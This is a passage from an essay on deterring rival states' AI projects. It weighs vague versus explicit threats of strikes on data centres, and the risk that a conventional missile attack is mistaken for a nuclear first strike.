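Hendrycks and Khoja defend keeping the threat vague, while anyone who fears that a strike could be mistaken for a nuclear one wants it to be clearly non-nuclear. These aims are compatible up to a point, because the vagueness Hendrycks and Khoja defend concerns when a state would act. A government can leave that open and still say how it would act, for example that it would use only certain missiles, that none of them has a nuclear version, and that it would send word through a particular channel. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a similar split for deterring attacks on American AI. Officials would work from a detailed and largely classified framework, and the public statement would be short and deliberately less specific.

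Being explicit about the means of attack has drawbacks. If Washington promised to use only cruise missiles, China would know which of its data centres were out of range and which air defences to strengthen. It would also know that the United States had ruled out its fastest weapons, which some American officials would see as giving up leverage. But warning officers can recognise a pattern of attack only if someone has described it to them, so Washington would have to disclose some of these details publicly, or at least to Beijing.

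Vagueness about when a state would strike creates a harder problem, because it also affects how the victim interprets the strike. Suppose Chinese leaders believe that a conventional American attack on their AI sites is nine times as likely as a nuclear first strike. If a satellite alert fits both equally well, they should think there is a 10% chance that the missiles are nuclear. But if the red line was so vague that they didn't know they had crossed it, they wouldn't expect a conventional attack and might think the two equally likely. The chance would then be 50%, the point at which, in the earlier example, a leader who feared losing the whole nuclear force would have reason to fire.

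Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer. They expect continuing talks to clarify how each side would respond to particular developments, and early acts of sabotage to convey this if talks fail. That is plausible for a cyberattack, which the victim has days to interpret, but less so if the first clear signal is a missile, which the victim has to interpret before it lands.

The threat could therefore be vague in ordinary times, but before attacking, the state would have to issue an ultimatum naming the project, the deadline and the kind of attack. An ultimatum would do more than any hotline to help the rival recognise the strike for what it was. But it would also give the rival weeks to move its chips and scatter its mobile nuclear missiles, and it would publicly commit the attacker to a war it might have preferred to avoid.
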